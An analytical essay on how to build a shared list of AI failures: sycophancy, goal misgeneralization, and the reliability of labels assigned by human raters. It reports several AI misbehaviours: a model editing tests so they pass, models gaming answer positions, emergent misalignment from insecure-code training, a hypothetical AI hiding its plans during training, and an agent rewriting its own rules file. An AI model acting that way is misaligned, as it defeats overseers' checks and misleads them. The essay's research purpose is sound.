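| **Variant:** Retreating after a bare question | A form of retreating under pushback in which the user only asks whether the model is sure | A model changes a correct classification after "Are you sure?" | A model checks its work and keeps the answer, with a note about what remains uncertain |

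Whether near misses are counted affects the measured rate of sycophancy. According to *PARROT*, SycEval found an overall rate of about 58%, but most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. The draft entry for retreating under pushback would exclude those changes, which would cut the rate by more than half. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests both whether a model resists wrong suggestions and whether it accepts correct ones. A model that never changed its answer would pass a test of resistance alone, but it would be a poor assistant.

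Emotional validation has a similar difficulty. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark designed not to penalize empathy, objects that acknowledging a user's feelings raises the score on *ELEPHANT*. Its researchers wrote cold replies to keep those scores as low as possible, and most of the replies failed a separate check for appropriate validation. *ELEPHANT* itself warns that the scoring model sometimes counts advice to "be empathetic" as validation because of the word "empathetic". The near miss in the draft is meant to keep ordinary kindness out of the results.

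The entry for inflated assessment also covers criticism the model omits. A tutor that doesn't mention a gap in a student's proof has assessed the proof too favorably, even if it offers no praise. A tester can detect this by submitting the same proof under another name and comparing the criticism.

The list has no entry for enthusiasm because readers in Rehani and colleagues' studies liked it, and a model can be enthusiastic without misjudging anything. The list could include it later if someone documents harm from enthusiasm itself.

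The narrow Variant is included because it has a simple, repeatable test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which such challenges changed a model's answer on an average of 46% of classifications across ten models and seven tasks. A team that repeated this experiment could report its result under the Variant, and anyone studying pushback in general could include that result.

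### When to split an entry

Another researcher could draw a different tree from the same evidence, so the list needs a rule for splitting entries. There are at least four candidates: two behaviors could get separate entries if they need different tests, have different remedies, change independently inside the model or cause different harm. These rules disagree even on a few simple pairs:

| Pair of behaviors | Different test? | Different remedy? | Independent inside the model? | Different harm? |
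|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a false belief and inflating praise | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in three models | Probably |
| Adopting a position and retreating under pushback | Yes | Probably not | Unknown | Often not |
| Retreating on a math answer and on a medical answer | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

Testing is the most practical basis for a split, because an outsider can test a model without seeing how it works. A single question can reveal whether a model adopts the user's position, while detecting a retreat takes at least one more message. But if every difference between tests justified a split, every benchmark would get its own entry. One test might count how many objections a model withstands and another how often it gives way to the first, even though both measure retreat. It is better to ask whether one well-designed test could detect both behaviors. Facts and opinions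 can share an entry because a tester can present opposite beliefs about either and see whether the model's answers change to match. Ye and colleagues' experts also rated deference on the two about equally sycophantic.

A rule based on remedies resembles CVE's test of whether flaws are "independently fixable", but a change to a model is rarely as contained as a change to a line of code. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Gemini with 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. An instruction to put truth ahead of agreement lowered the average severity from 2.21 to 1.16 on a five-point scale. On demands for praise, it fell from 3.27 to 1.28, although the instruction didn't mention praise. This suggests that agreement and praise can share a remedy, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues could change them separately. The evidence is weak, because a Gemini model scored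 the responses and the people who checked a sample included Keough and three family members. Ye and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic, which used new training data to roughly halve sycophancy in relationship advice and saw improvement on other subjects too.

Ideas about the right remedy can also change quickly. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 89% of experts blamed training on human preferences for most sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that, before this training began, models already had at least 92% of the score they would have right after it on each test. The models were small, and some of their earlier training data came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the experts may still be partly right. But entries divided by the best-known remedy would have needed revision.

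Independent change inside a model is stronger evidence that two behaviors are distinct, but finding it requires access to the activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT. This evidence also doesn't show which behaviors are failures, since genuine agreement has its own direction too. It can still help prevent needless splits. In LLaMA-3.3-70B, the directions Vennemeyer and colleagues found from arithmetic and from general facts had a cosine similarity of 0.68, which is some reason not to create a separate entry for each subject.

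Harm is the hardest basis for dividing sycophancy consistently. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which validating language mainly increased users' enjoyment, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. That supports separating validation from agreement. But backing down in the same way can spoil a homework answer or lead to an overdose, depending on the question. A California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on a user's autonomy and decisions. That definition may suit a law, but a tester would have to work out which behaviors have that effect.

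The most workable rule is to create separate Base entries when a tester can show that a model has one behavior without the other and a reader can tell from the transcripts which is present. Adopting a user's position and inflating praise clearly qualify as separate entries. Adopting a position and retreating under pushback probably do too, but the evidence is less secure because the benchmarks that moved in opposite directions differed in subject (opinions or facts) as well as in when the user disagreed. Someone should run both tests on the same factual questions before treating the split as settled.

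Retreats on mathematical and medical questions would share an entry under this rule, with the subject recorded in each observation because results can vary widely by subject. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up study by Vennemeyer and others, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning but 0.3% on chemistry. A tester who used only chemistry questions would have concluded that the model almost never praises excessively.

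### The case for one broad entry

A single entry for sycophancy would let people report absurd praise from a chatbot without first studying a tree of subtypes. The term is easy to remember, and one reply can contain several forms at once, as when a model calls a user brilliant and repeats the user's mistake. Rehani and colleagues found a general factor, which suggests that readers perceive something common to these forms. A single entry would also collect more reports, which could reveal a widespread problem sooner than if the reports were split among five entries. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being "overly flattering or agreeable", the public could understand the complaint without knowing how much of each form was present.

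A broad entry is much less useful for measuring progress. SmolLM3's average on the three benchmarks rose from 59.5% for the base model to 69.6% for the finished assistant. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the model had become more sycophantic in general, and would miss the 23-point fall in how often it gave way to objections. The average also combines three quite different scales as if they were the same.

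Companies' announcements have the same problem. Ye and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model still scored as substantially sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. Both could be true if the changes affected behavior that the benchmark doesn't test.

The list could therefore accept reports from the public under the Class, and a reviewer could add a Base entry when the transcript supports one. Measured rates should go under a Base or Variant from the start, so that each rate refers to one specific behavior.

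## Can failures such as goal misgeneralization be listed by cause?

Goal misgeneralization is harder to list than sycophancy because the term refers to the cause of a behavior, whatever the behavior looks like. An agent that follows the wrong partner from sphere to sphere and an assistant that books the cheapest ticket for a traveler in a hurry may both have misgeneralized a goal, though their transcripts have nothing in common. Either could also have gone wrong for another reason.

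### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard experiment, which predates today's AI assistants, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else.

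The computer generated many levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a route, but in all of them the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in each test level. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Throughout training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and the agent had learned to go right.

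The researchers trained more agents and varied how often the coin's position was random during training. Random positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The reward was the same each time, so this is strong evidence that the choice of levels caused the failure.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 runs in which it got that far. But the agent's critic, a separate component that estimates how many points to expect, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The researchers had full access to a small system and still found a different unintended goal in each of these two parts.

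Scores alone can hide the failure, because an agent that runs to the right will often bump into the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, written τ. One probability, p_agt(τ), is how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal. The other, p_dev(τ), is how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed routine. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

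p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed a broader definition that covers any system that learns. It has three conditions, all of which apply to the new setting:

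- The model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behavior does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behavior does fit some other goal.

A model counts as capable of a task if people can quickly get it to do the task well, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training. Shah and colleagues call this part provisional. They do not require the model to represent a goal internally.

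Shah and colleagues could not apply their definition of goal misgeneralization to every case they found. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have included so few harmful questions that informative answers were always helpful and harmless too, in which case it could have learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded advice like this. In that case the feedback was faulty, and this was not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues left the question open, and an ordinary user who saw the same reply would have had even less evidence about its cause.

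### The same ambiguity in language models

In an August 2026 experiment, language models faced a choice much like the one in CoinRun. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and rewarded models for correct answers. The correct answer was always option A in one training version, while its position varied in the other. Both versions rewarded only correct answers, but in the first a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by choosing A.

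They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answer positions shuffled. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After the biased training, it answered 26% correctly and chose A 99% of the time. Always choosing A would give the right answer about a quarter of the time, so the model's preference for that position explains nearly all of its score.

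In at least some of their wrong answers, the models meet Shah and colleagues' condition that the capability is still there. They wrote out their reasoning before answering, and in about 29% of the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers, the reasoning contained the right number but the model chose the wrong option. For the biased Qwen2.5-3B, an automatic check put this rate at 19% and an AI judge put it at 66%. After ordinary training, the same two measures put it at 0% and 6%.

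Another of their tests shows how misleading a transcript can be. The researchers asked models to choose between a harmful option and honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and in none when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first set of answers would probably report that the model had bad values. The test used a single prompt, so it does not show how often this happens, but an outsider can easily run the same check by swapping the options.

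Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, resisted the shortcut. Size alone did not prevent the failure, since the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%. The study also illustrates the confusion over names. Its title refers to reward hacking, but Mishra and colleagues define the failure they study as goal misgeneralization and explain that language model researchers use "reward hacking" for the broader family.

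### Four explanations for an edited test

Outside such experiments, nobody controls the training so neatly. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a review from 2026, cites a report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a file of tests so that all of them passed. The review files this under specification gaming. The same edit could have at least four origins:

| Explanation | What happened in training | Evidence that would support it |
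|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | The automatic checker rewarded runs in which the model had edited a test | Training records that contain such runs |
| Misgeneralized goal | The model never edited a test, and "make the tests pass" always coincided with "repair the program" | Records with no such runs, from a model that can repair the program |
| Imitation | The model learned from code whose authors had loosened or deleted failing tests | The habit appears before any reward training and weakens if developers remove such code from the training text |
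| Incompetence | The model never learned to find this kind of bug | The model still fails when it can't change the tests |

There may also be no failure at all, if the test was wrong and the model corrected it.

An outsider can check for incompetence by locking the test file. If the model then repairs the program, it already had the ability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses similar reasoning for game-playing agents. It looks at how the agents perform in levels where the intended and unintended goals coincide, and how well they pursue the unintended goal in levels where the two differ. In a game about opening chests, for example, it counts the keys an agent carries. Levels where the goals differ have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys has collected more than it can use.

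A score of zero does not prove that a model lacks an ability either. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on transcripts of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model was then rewarded only for correct answers to A questions. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The rewards had made the model behave like Alice, who refuses B questions. Barzdukas and colleagues built this failure on purpose and do not expect natural ones to look much like it, but it is still a good reason to vary the setting before recording that a model lacks an ability.

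Locking the file cannot show which of the other three explanations is right, because each could be true of a capable model that edits tests when it can. Finding out requires the training records or earlier versions of the model. The causes can also combine. A model might first edit a test because programmers sometimes do, and a careless checker might then reward the edit until it became a habit.

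Langosco and colleagues also propose scoring the behavior with the original reward. The score is high if the system is gaming its specification and low if it has misgeneralized its goal. This works for CoinRun, where running past the coin earns nothing. The checker would give the edited test full marks, which points to specification gaming. But if the model never edited a test during training, the checker's weakness was present throughout training without affecting any reward.

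### Outer and inner misalignment

Researchers have argued about such cases for years, using the terms outer and inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the objective that developers train on differs from what they want. In inner misalignment, the objective is right but the trained system pursues something else. Specification gaming is the usual example of outer misalignment, and goal misgeneralization is the usual example of inner misalignment.

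Rohin Shah, who led the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, tested this division on more than ten full-time alignment researchers and reported the result in an online post, *Pop quiz*. In his first scenario, an AI system proposes changes to software, and programmers reward it by accepting the useful ones. They judge correctly throughout training. After release, the system imprisons people and makes them accept useless changes. His second scenario adds only that the system was already planning this during training and wrote useful changes to avoid suspicion. Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. Both answers can't be right, because the second scenario is the first with more detail.

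Shah considers three ways to make the division precise:

- *By objective.* One compares what the designers wanted, what they trained on and what the system does. This requires knowing what reward the system would have received in situations that never came up. If the objective was "a programmer judges the change useful", the failure in the quiz is inner. If it was "a programmer clicks accept", the failure is outer.
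- *By feedback.* One asks whether the rewards actually given were good. This avoids imaginary situations, but people still have to decide whether a good result achieved for a bad reason deserved its reward.
- *By root cause.* Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* asks whether the failure came primarily from wrong rewards or from the way the system generalized. Shah sees this as an improvement but notes that a failure often has no single root cause.

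If the model never edited tests in training, the first two methods give the edited test different labels. Under one method, the failure is outer because the checker would have rewarded an edit, which makes the objective faulty. The other method classifies it as inner, since every reward the checker gave was deserved and the feedback was therefore good. No further facts about the model would settle which label is correct.

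Some commenters defended the division. One pointed out that a reward nobody gave can't have influenced the model, which is a good reason to prefer the feedback-based method. Another classed both of Shah's scenarios as inner misalignment, because the system never received a reward for unwanted behavior. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes stating in advance what the reward and the training process are each responsible for. A list could apply such a rule consistently, but its labels would match another list's only if both divided responsibility the same way.

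Shah accepts that some cases are clear, including CoinRun and the boat that circled for points. But he advises against sorting arbitrary failures by cause, and a shared list should not do it either, because most reports will come from people who know much less about the training than he assumed in his quiz.

More detailed schemes also have unclear boundaries between categories. *A misalignment taxonomy* gives five reasons for inner misalignment and two for outer. One of the inner reasons is that a system learns to pursue something that always accompanied the objective in training, as in CoinRun. One of the outer reasons is that rewards for capability overwhelm the training meant to make the system behave well. The taxonomy also lists a bias in the procedure that adjusts the model as an inner reason, but a commenter replied that it was definitely outer, and the taxonomy's author agreed that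 the classification was not obvious.

Training stages do not separate failures cleanly in practice, although sorting by stage looks simpler because developers know which stages a model went through. In principle, predicting human text could pass on human vices, training on people's approval could produce flattery, and training on automatic checks could produce cheating that satisfies only a task's literal wording. But Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was present before preference training began. A developer may also train a new model to imitate transcripts from an older one that learned to cheat because of a faulty reward. The new model would then have acquired the habit by imitation, even though it originated in the older model's reward.

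### One training change and many behaviors

The best argument for recording causes is a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o further on code with deliberate security holes, which the sample answers did not mention to the user. The model then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans, in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A list organized only by behavior would put these results in at least three entries, and a developer might try to fix each one separately even though they all came from one set of training examples.

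In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with other training data and with reinforcement learning, so it isn't tied to one stage of training. They identified activation patterns that resemble bad characters. One of these, a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it.

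Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern could also make previously well-behaved models misaligned, at rates of up to 62%. On this account, the model learns the bad character by imitation and the narrow training brings it out, so even a single case has two causes.

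It is less clear that every case of emergent misalignment works the same way inside the model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports respectively. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how far each pushed the original model's activations toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the expected number would be 5³ ÷ 368², or about 0.001. The copies share a parent, so some overlap is unsurprising, but the heads also affected behavior. Each figure below is the share of misaligned answers after the researchers replaced the output of five heads with the original model's:

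| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The evidence comes from one small model and nine prompts, and the effect was much weaker for medical advice.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a single mechanism for emergent misalignment. They compared the directions in a model's activations that correspond to misalignment after different kinds of training. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's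 direction from the medical model raised that rate to 15.28%.

The two studies are compatible, because all three of Haseeb and Tahir's training sets consist of bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found that such sets resemble each other. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, so format seems to matter a great deal. Misalignment was also strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance from that data and "evilness". An entry for "emergent misalignment" could therefore name the training change as the cause with some confidence, but it should not imply that one repair will work for all cases.

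Claims about repairs need the same care. Wang and colleagues restored good behavior with a few hundred harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw recovery after only about 40, and the repaired model resisted attempts to misalign it again. But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again, and they concluded that most of the apparent rapid recovery had depended on the difference in length.

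### M-CARE and Model Medicine

In two connected papers from March 2026, the physician and researcher Jihoon Jeong proposes classifying failures by cause. *Model Medicine* separates a model's Core (its trained parameters) from the Shells around it, which include its instructions, environment and hardware. *M-CARE* adds a standard form for case reports and a collection of 20 cases.

Distinguishing failures caused by training from those caused by instructions is useful because they need different fixes. Two models may both invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions require it to answer even when it is unsure. New instructions would help only the second. Unlike the division into outer and inner misalignment, this distinction can be partly tested by outsiders, who can change a model's instructions and see whether the behavior stops.

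It also covers failures that don't originate in training. *Model Medicine* describes an agent with a file that defined its personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of the changes itself, including deleting the phrase "eager to please". The model's parameters did not change during that time.

The evidence is thin so far. Eight of the 20 cases are observations of agents in use, eight are laboratory experiments and four come from published work. M-CARE grades its evidence on four levels, and Jeong reports that only one case reaches the level of a controlled experiment and none has been independently replicated. In that experiment, instructions overrode a model's cooperative habits in five games. An index of the instructions' influence ranged from 0.75 in a game about trust to 0.10 in chess. This is reasonable evidence that instructions can change behavior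 a great deal, but weaker evidence of a disorder, because a model that stops cooperating when instructed to compete may be doing what its developer asked.

The categories do not follow a single principle either. "RLHF Performance Artifacts" names a training method, "Context & Memory Conditions" names a part of the system, and "Stress, Methodology, & Boundary Conditions" combines difficult circumstances with problems in how people ran the study. The agent that rewrote its own file could belong under memory or identity. Jeong calls the classification a working hypothesis. *Model Medicine* also states that only the first of its five layers of diagnosis is complete, the last three are still concepts, and its framework for treatment is entirely theoretical.

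The report form may outlast the categories. It has separate places for findings about the Core, the observed behavior, the Shell and the causal path between them, so a reader can see when nobody has examined one of these. It also has a place for alternative diagnoses. Someone reporting on an edited test could leave the causal path blank and list all four explanations, which would be more honest than confidently choosing one.

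### Three designs for a list

Suppose testers file 100 reports of agents that edited tests, and developers release the relevant training records for 10 of them.

A list organized by behavior can accept all 100 under one entry. It can show how common the behavior is and whether a new model still has it. But it gives an engineer little help in fixing the behavior, because the fix depends on the cause. A better checker would help with a faulty reward, while more varied training tasks would help with a misgeneralized goal. The list also wouldn't show that edited tests and malicious advice in the same model came from one change in its training.

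A list organized by cause would suit that engineer much better, but its maintainers could confidently place only 10 of the reports. They would have to reject the other 90 or guess. If a developer later released more records, some reports would move to different entries, and any citations of their old entries would be wrong. CWE and the Bugs Framework can require root causes because analysts can often read the faulty code.

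The remaining design keeps a list of behaviors and a separate list of causes, and joins them with links. Each link applies to a particular case and carries a stated confidence. Some of the cases above would look like this:

| Behavior | Proposed cause | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses option A whatever it contains | Misgeneralized goal | Shown by experiment | Mishra and colleagues changed only the position of the correct answers |
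| Gives advice on stealing | Misgeneralized goal | Possible | Training may have included few harmful questions |
| Gives advice on stealing | Faulty feedback | Possible | OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first |
| Gives malicious advice on many subjects | Narrow training on insecure code | Shown by experiment | The behavior appeared after that training |
| Edits a test so that it passes | Faulty reward | Possible | Nobody has published the training records |

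The list links InstructGPT's advice to two possible causes, so it can record the disagreement without settling it. New evidence changes a link but not the identifiers of the behavior or the cause. The links also work in reverse, so a reader who looks up insecure code as a cause would find all the behaviors it has produced.

This design takes more work to run because somebody has to review the links, and most will stay at "possible" for as long as developers keep their training records private. Readers may also mistake a possible link for an established one, much as they mistake a CVE number for proof of a security flaw. Pittaras and McGregor's "potential" labels could be misread in the same way. Each link should therefore cite evidence about its own case, and anyone who counts causes should leave out the links marked "possible".

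The linked design is still the best of the three because the people who see a failure usually aren't the people who can explain it. A user or outside tester can add an observation under a behavior on the day it happens. The developer or a researcher with access to the model can add the cause later if anyone finds it.

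## Would different people give the same failure the same label?

Links between behaviors and causes are useful only if testers match their observations to the right behavior. If one reader labels a transcript "retreating under pushback" and another sees an ordinary correction, the measured rate of the failure depends on who reads the transcripts. Researchers test for this by giving the same cases to several people and comparing their labels.

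### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of cases on which two people agree is easy to calculate but can mislead, because people who assign labels at random also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would be expected to agree if each kept their overall rates of "yes" and "no" but ignored the content of the transcripts.

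Suppose two people check 100 transcripts for unwarranted praise. Both find it in 20, neither finds it in 60, and each finds it in 10 where the other does not. They agree on 80% of the transcripts. Since each says yes 30% of the time, by chance alone they would both say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and both say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for 58% agreement. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

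Now suppose they look for something rarer, such as a model encouraging a user's delusion. Both find it in 2 transcripts, neither finds it in 88, and each finds it in 5 where the other does not. Agreement rises to 90%, but each person now finds the failure in only 7% of transcripts, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 87%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23.

The lower figure reflects a real problem. In the second case, people agreed on only 2 of the 12 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, compared with 20 of 40 in the first. The 88 transcripts that nobody flagged provide little evidence about whether the definition is clear.

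Rare failures are hard to label reliably, partly because false alarms can easily outnumber genuine cases. If 2 transcripts in 100 contain the failure and a reader wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the reader will make about five false alarms and at most two correct finds. Kappa is also less stable when a failure is rare. If the two people settled one disputed transcript as a yes, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.35 in the second case, but only from 0.52 to 0.55 in the first.

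A small test may not include a rare failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses 26 narrow labels to classify 3,211 runs in which teams of AI agents failed. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but only about 81% of the narrow labels, and sycophancy was among the labels that needed the largest samples to appear. Researchers who test agreement on 50 such runs may not learn whether people can recognize sycophancy.

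### Raters who helped write the definitions

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of labeling for agent failures, introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes, such as repeating a step or failing to ask for clarification. Three annotators labeled five records of agents' work in each of three rounds and revised the definitions between rounds. Their agreement, measured by kappa, reached 0.88 in the final rounds.

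Other teams have worked similarly. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, revised their taxonomy of failures by scientific research agents over five rounds of labeling. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, assigned each failed run to one of nine categories by the first mistake the agent did not recover from. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, labeled service outages at Microsoft, so their categories cover the infrastructure that runs models rather than the models' behavior.

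Two studies involved less negotiation. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, trained annotators on practice cases, then measured their agreement on 536 failures. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gave an outside engineer only definitions and descriptions of incidents.

| Study | What people labeled | Preparation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Five records per round, 14 failure modes | Three rounds, with definitions revised in between | 0.88 |
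| Fei and colleagues | 50 research runs, 45 failure patterns | Five rounds, with the taxonomy revised along the way | 0.85 |
| Barke and colleagues | 30 runs, nine categories | Shared guidelines, and runs from the settings that shaped the categories | 0.89 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 31 outages, four causes | A pilot round, then revised rules | 0.89 |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 runs, four overlapping categories | Practice on reference cases | 0.57 |
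| Bajaj | 20 incidents, six classes | Definitions only | 1.00 |

The high figures in the first four rows are good evidence that a small team can learn to apply a taxonomy consistently, but weaker evidence that strangers would. After several rounds of discussion, annotators remember how they settled the awkward cases, while a newcomer has only the definitions. A team is also likely to stop revising when the number looks good. The most relevant test for a shared list would use raters who have seen the entry but never discussed it with the people who wrote it.

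Barke and colleagues came close to such a test. They froze their definitions and labeled 45 runs from other sources, which shows that the categories can be used outside the three settings that produced them. But they measured agreement only on runs from those three settings. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 on systems they had not used before, though they attribute that figure to an AI judge in one place and to human raters in another.

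Small samples add to the uncertainty. For the 31 outages, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. Bajaj's perfect score is based on 20 incidents, and two people who agree on 86% of such cases in the long run would match on all 20 about one time in 20. One of the two raters had written the taxonomy. The other was a fresh rater, but Bajaj discloses that this engineer wrote one of the papers cited as related work. Some of the descriptions stated what had gone wrong, which made the task easier than reading raw transcripts.

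### The study of 536 failures

Luan and colleagues provide the most informative test because their sample is large and they report agreement on several questions. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and kept the runs that failed. They condensed some of MAST's failure modes into four categories, any number of which could apply to a run. Three annotators with software engineering backgrounds labeled every run independently, and a fourth reviewed their work and made the final decision. The agreement figures cover only the first three annotators' original labels.

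Kappa was 0.81 for the type of step where the run went wrong, such as a decision by an agent or a call to a tool. It was 0.62 for the main category and 0.57 for the exact set of categories. The last test is strict, because two people who choose the same two categories still disagree if one of them adds a third. Still, it matters for a list that allows several entries per transcript.

"Repeated or Stalled Progress" had the lowest kappa, 0.37, although pairs of annotators agreed on it 79% of the time. An agent that searches again with different words may be stuck in a loop or making a sensible second attempt. Under the guidelines, repetition counts only after the record has established that the current plan can't succeed, so an annotator has to decide when the plan became hopeless.

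The measured rate of a failure can depend heavily on who labels the runs. The kappa and the raw agreement together imply that the three annotators used this category for about 21% of runs on average, while the fourth annotator used it for 288 of the 536 runs, or 54%. A developer could therefore publish either figure as the rate of stalled agents, using the same transcripts and definitions.

Agreement can be low even among experts on a narrow question. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators judged whether agents had grounded what they told each other or had, for example, stated counts without confirming them. Their kappa was 0.40. People who use a shared list without training should probably expect agreement closer to this, or to Luan and colleagues' figures, than to the 0.88 for MAST. Splitting a broad entry is worthwhile only if these people can tell the narrower entries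 apart.

### Weakness types and severity scores

Software's lists have had much longer to settle their definitions, and analysts can often read the faulty code. Even so, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, found that the labels are often imprecise. They built an AI tool that reads a vulnerability's report, code and repair, and chooses a CWE entry. A second model then compares this choice with the label in the National Vulnerability Database. They applied the tool to 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software:

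| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The tool and the database chose the same entry | 49.70% |
| They chose different entries, and both were defensible | 31.37% |
| The database was right and the tool was wrong | 15.30% |
| The evidence contradicted the database's label | 3.63% |

Two of the researchers checked the 564 cases in the last row by hand and confirmed 434 as mistakes. The audit compares existing labels with a tool's choices, so it does not show how often two human analysts would agree. The tool also chose the right entry for only 85 of 100 other vulnerabilities, which the researchers had selected because the correct label was clear.

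Agreement varied widely by weakness type. The tool agreed exactly with 89% of the cross-site scripting labels but only 26% of those for the broader "Incorrect Authorization". The most common confirmed error was labeling a consequence instead of a cause. In one case, a program could reuse a number that its encryption required to be unique, which helped attackers obtain a key. The database listed the flaw as exposure of sensitive information, so anyone searching for programs with the encryption mistake would have missed it.

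The rate of exact matches also varied by the organization that assigned the CVE identifier. Among the larger organizations, it ranged from 39% for Red Hat to 84% for Wordfence. This may be partly because they handle different kinds of flaws.

People agree even less about some parts of a severity score. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common vulnerabilities. One part of the score, called Scope, records whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. Participants split about 60% to 40% on each vulnerability, with the majority saying it did not. Every result for Scope was below 0.1 on Finn's coefficient, another measure of agreement, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

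Agreement was similarly poor on whether stored cross-site scripting needs the victim's help. The attacker's code is stored on a page and runs when somebody visits, and some participants counted the visit as help while others did not. The official examples indicate that it counts, but over 30% of the participants had never consulted the documentation. Participants who knew the rules in it scored vulnerabilities more accurately, while years of experience made no difference.

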